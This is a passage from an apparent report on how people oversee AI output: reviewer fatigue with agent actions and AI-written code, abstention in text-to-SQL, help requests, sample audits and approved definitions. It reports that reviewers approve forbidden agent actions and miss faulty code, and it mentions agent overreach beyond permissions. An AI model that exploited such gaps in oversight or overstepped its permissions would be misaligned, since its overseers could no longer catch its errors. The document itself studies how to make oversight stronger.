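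The second display adds the exact action to the first display's description in words, so comparing the two is close to a test of leverage. Adding the action cut approval of forbidden actions by about 12 percentage points and took reviewers seven more seconds per decision. With the best display, reviewers took twice as long as with the short description and still approved about a quarter of the forbidden actions. Its advantage over the plain log could be due to chance. Half of the actions in this study were forbidden, so reviewers who rarely see a forbidden action might do worse.

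Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, tested attention over a series of tasks by giving 36 programmers a coding agent that sometimes wrote faulty code that passed the automatic checks. The programmers knew that these checks covered only basic functions, but they fixed the fault in just 28 of the 71 tasks that had one. In 79% of the tasks where they missed it, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they fixed the fault and 5.8 minutes on those where they didn't, so a review that feels quick and easy may be a sign that the reviewer has missed something.

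Seeing the agent fail made people more careful only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden faults when the previous task had contained an obvious failure, but only one of 11 when one correct task came in between. The size of the drop is uncertain because the groups were small and the tasks varied a lot in difficulty, but the result suggests that an occasional visible error won't keep a reviewer alert all day.

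### The review load from AI-written code

Software teams already face this problem at scale. Before a change goes into a shared project, its author usually submits it as a pull request, which someone else reviews. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed pull requests written by AI agents in 2025, using a dataset of 11,429 reviews in public projects.

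| | Earliest tenth of reviews | Latest tenth of reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Reviewer requested changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on the code per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |

The changes didn't get smaller over this period, and approval of human-written pull requests fell in the same projects. The median time from submission to review rose from 3.9 hours in the first half of each reviewer's record to 13.5 hours in the second half. Yu and colleagues think the increase probably reflects longer queues, with reviewers spending less time on inspection.

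The agents' code may have improved, in which case approving more of it would be reasonable. Reviewers may also have commented less because there was less to criticise. The dataset doesn't show how many faults they let through at each stage, which we would need to know to distinguish habit from justified trust.

Companies may add to the review load on purpose. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company whose technology chief set a target in June 2025 of doubling merged pull requests per engineer. If every change still needs a human review, engineers who meet that target must either spend twice as long reviewing or give each change half the time. Removing one check can also add work at the next. Anthropic reports that business users who let its agent act without asking permission submit about 25% more pull requests, all of which someone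 may have to read.

### Declining to answer

A system can avoid some of the review by withholding any answer that its verifier rejects. Researchers call this selective generation and measure it by coverage (the share of questions the system answers) and selective accuracy (the share of those answers that are correct).

Alrashed and colleagues tested this with a generator that was right 73.0% of the time when it answered everything. When it answered only if all three of their verifiers accepted the query, its accuracy rose to 83.1%, but its coverage fell to 59.2%. For every 1,000 questions, this means:

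| | Correct answers | Wrong answers | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers everything | 730 | 270 | 0 |
| Answers only if all three verifiers accept | 492 | 100 | 408 |

The system avoids 170 wrong answers by withholding 238 correct ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Alrashed and colleagues use a score from TrustSQL, an earlier project on when text-to-SQL systems should abstain:

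$$U_X = \frac{n_{\text{correct}} - X\, n_{\text{incorrect}}}{Q}$$

Here *Q* is the number of questions and *X* is the harm of a wrong answer relative to the benefit of a correct one. An unanswered question scores zero. If *X* is 1, answering everything scores 0.46 and the selective system scores 0.39. If *X* is 2, the scores are 0.19 and 0.29. The two systems break even when *X* is 238/170, or about 1.4. When *X* is above about 4.9, even the selective system scores below zero, so it would be better to answer no questions. A company that considers a wrong figure ten times as harmful as a correct one is useful would need a much better verifier or human review.

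TrustSQL's own method abstains at two points. A trained classifier first screens out questions that are ambiguous or that the database can't answer, and an error detector then checks the SQL for the rest. Screening first avoids generating queries that nobody can use. But the classifier has to learn to recognize the questions it should screen out, and Alrashed and colleagues suspect that training on part of each benchmark made this easier than it would be elsewhere.

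In the illustration with 10,000 queries, withholding everything the verifier rejects would take no review time and leave 603 wrong answers, compared with 998 after human review. Human review leaves more because the illustration has reviewers release every query they fail to repair. Reviewers should therefore also be able to withhold a query they aren't sure about. But withholding everything the verifier rejects would leave about 2,590 people a day without an answer even though the language model had written a correct query. If many of them then asked an analyst, the work would move to another department.

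### Asking for help only when stuck

Instead of giving up, a system can ask a person for the piece of information it lacks. Eckmann, Urban and colleagues (2026), in *HLR-SQL*, built a system that writes a query in stages, tests each part on the database, and can ask for help when a query fails or the request seems ambiguous. They tested it on Spider questions after splitting the databases' tables, so that a correct query needed more joins. With GPT-4o-mini as the model, the accuracy was:

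| Joins needed | Without help | With help |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60.0% | 64.2% |
| 5 | 33.5% | 53.0% |
| 10 | 9.0% | 24.8% |
| 20 | 8.3% | 20.8% |

The system asked for help more often on harder queries, where the help made more difference. It asked 14,483 questions about roughly 5,200 requests. A language model classified 78.2% of the questions, such as which column stores a film's genre, as answerable by someone who knew the data but not SQL. It estimated that each of the others, which were about SQL itself, would take more than two minutes to answer. Answering nearly three questions per request could easily take as long as reviewing the finished query.

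The gains are probably overstated, because a second language model played the human and could see the reference query, so it always had the right answer. The system also sometimes asked the wrong question. For example, when it had joined the wrong table and the database reported a missing column, it asked where the flight number was stored instead of whether it had joined the right table.

The main weakness for an overseer is that the system requests help only when it detects a problem. The singer query mistranslates "under 30" as `age <= 30`, but it runs without an error and the user's wording isn't ambiguous, so nothing would trigger a request for help. Selective help reduces interruptions, but it misses silent mistranslations like this one.

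### Auditing a random sample

A company can estimate how often its system is wrong from a random sample of queries. Suppose reviewers check 200 of the 10,000 daily queries, which takes about six and a half hours. If 15% are wrong, the sample will contain about 30 wrong queries, and the estimated error rate will usually fall between 10% and 20%. But the other 1,470 or so wrong queries will still reach users. If only 1% are wrong, the sample has a 13% chance of containing no wrong queries.

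An audit is most useful for mistakes that recur. If one sampled query counts school districts as schools, someone can correct the schema description and prevent the same mistake in every later query. It is much less useful for a rare mistake in an important report, which the sample will almost certainly miss.

The auditors also make mistakes. If they notice only 56% of the wrong queries, an error rate of 15% will look like 8.4%. The company can measure the share they notice by planting queries it knows are wrong and counting how many the auditors catch. This seems practical, since none of the radiologists in the breast-screening study reported noticing that a case had been planted. But the planted mistakes have to resemble the real ones, or the company will overestimate how many real mistakes the auditors catch.

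Planted mistakes may also keep reviewers alert. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes earlier research that tried seven ways to help people find rare targets, including working in pairs and forcing them to slow down. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and they also increased false alarms. Epping and colleagues found the same trade-off on a medical labelling app. People missed fewer cancerous cells but raised more false alarms on the other images when half of the images used for feedback showed cancerous cells, rather than a fifth. For SQL, planting mistakes would mean paying reviewers to check queries that nobody needs, and then paying for more time on correct queries that they had wrongly rejected.

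Knowing that someone is watching might help a little. In *Influence of being videotaped on the prevalence effect during visual search*, people missed fewer targets when a camera was recording them. But the experiment was short, and people may get used to a camera.

### Approving definitions once

Many questions in a company use the same few quantities, such as revenue or active customers. Experts can agree on a definition of each, store it in the database, and have the model use it instead of writing the calculation again. For the singers, such a definition might be

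```sql
CREATE VIEW concerts_per_singer AS
SELECT singer.id, singer.name,
       COUNT(performance.concert_id) AS concerts
FROM singer
LEFT JOIN performance ON singer.id = performance.singer_id
GROUP BY singer.id, singer.name;
```

A view is a stored query that other queries can use like a table. This one includes Cleo, with a count of 0. To list every singer with their number of concerts, the model now only has to write `SELECT name, concerts FROM concerts_per_singer`. To list only those who have performed, it adds `WHERE concerts > 0`. The join and the count, where the earlier queries went wrong, need only one careful review.

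If a company had 200 such definitions and experts spent an hour on each, the work would take 200 hours, which is less expert time than one day of reviewing all 10,000 queries. The experts could also test each definition on small databases, which would take too long to do for every casual question.

But one mistake in an approved definition affects every query that uses it, and people are less likely to question an officially approved figure. Definitions also go out of date, for example when a company adds a new kind of refund that the revenue calculation doesn't exclude. And the model can still choose the wrong definition or combine it incorrectly with the rest of the query. If the approved definition of total fees is just `SUM(annual_fee)`, a query that first joins `singer` to `performance` will still return 250 instead of 230, so the definition has to specify the table as well as the sum.

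No experiment seems to compare approved definitions with query-by-query review. The nearest evidence is from *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), in which some participants wrote rules in advance about what an AI agent could do, while others approved its actions one at a time. In the initial sample of 94 people, the written rules blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than case-by-case approval, though only 16 people were in the group that wrote rules. Database experts who define revenue have more time and knowledge than someone setting permissions for an assistant, so they may do better. They would still have to anticipate cases that they might notice only when a particular query came up, and someone would still need to check the SQL for questions that no definition covers.
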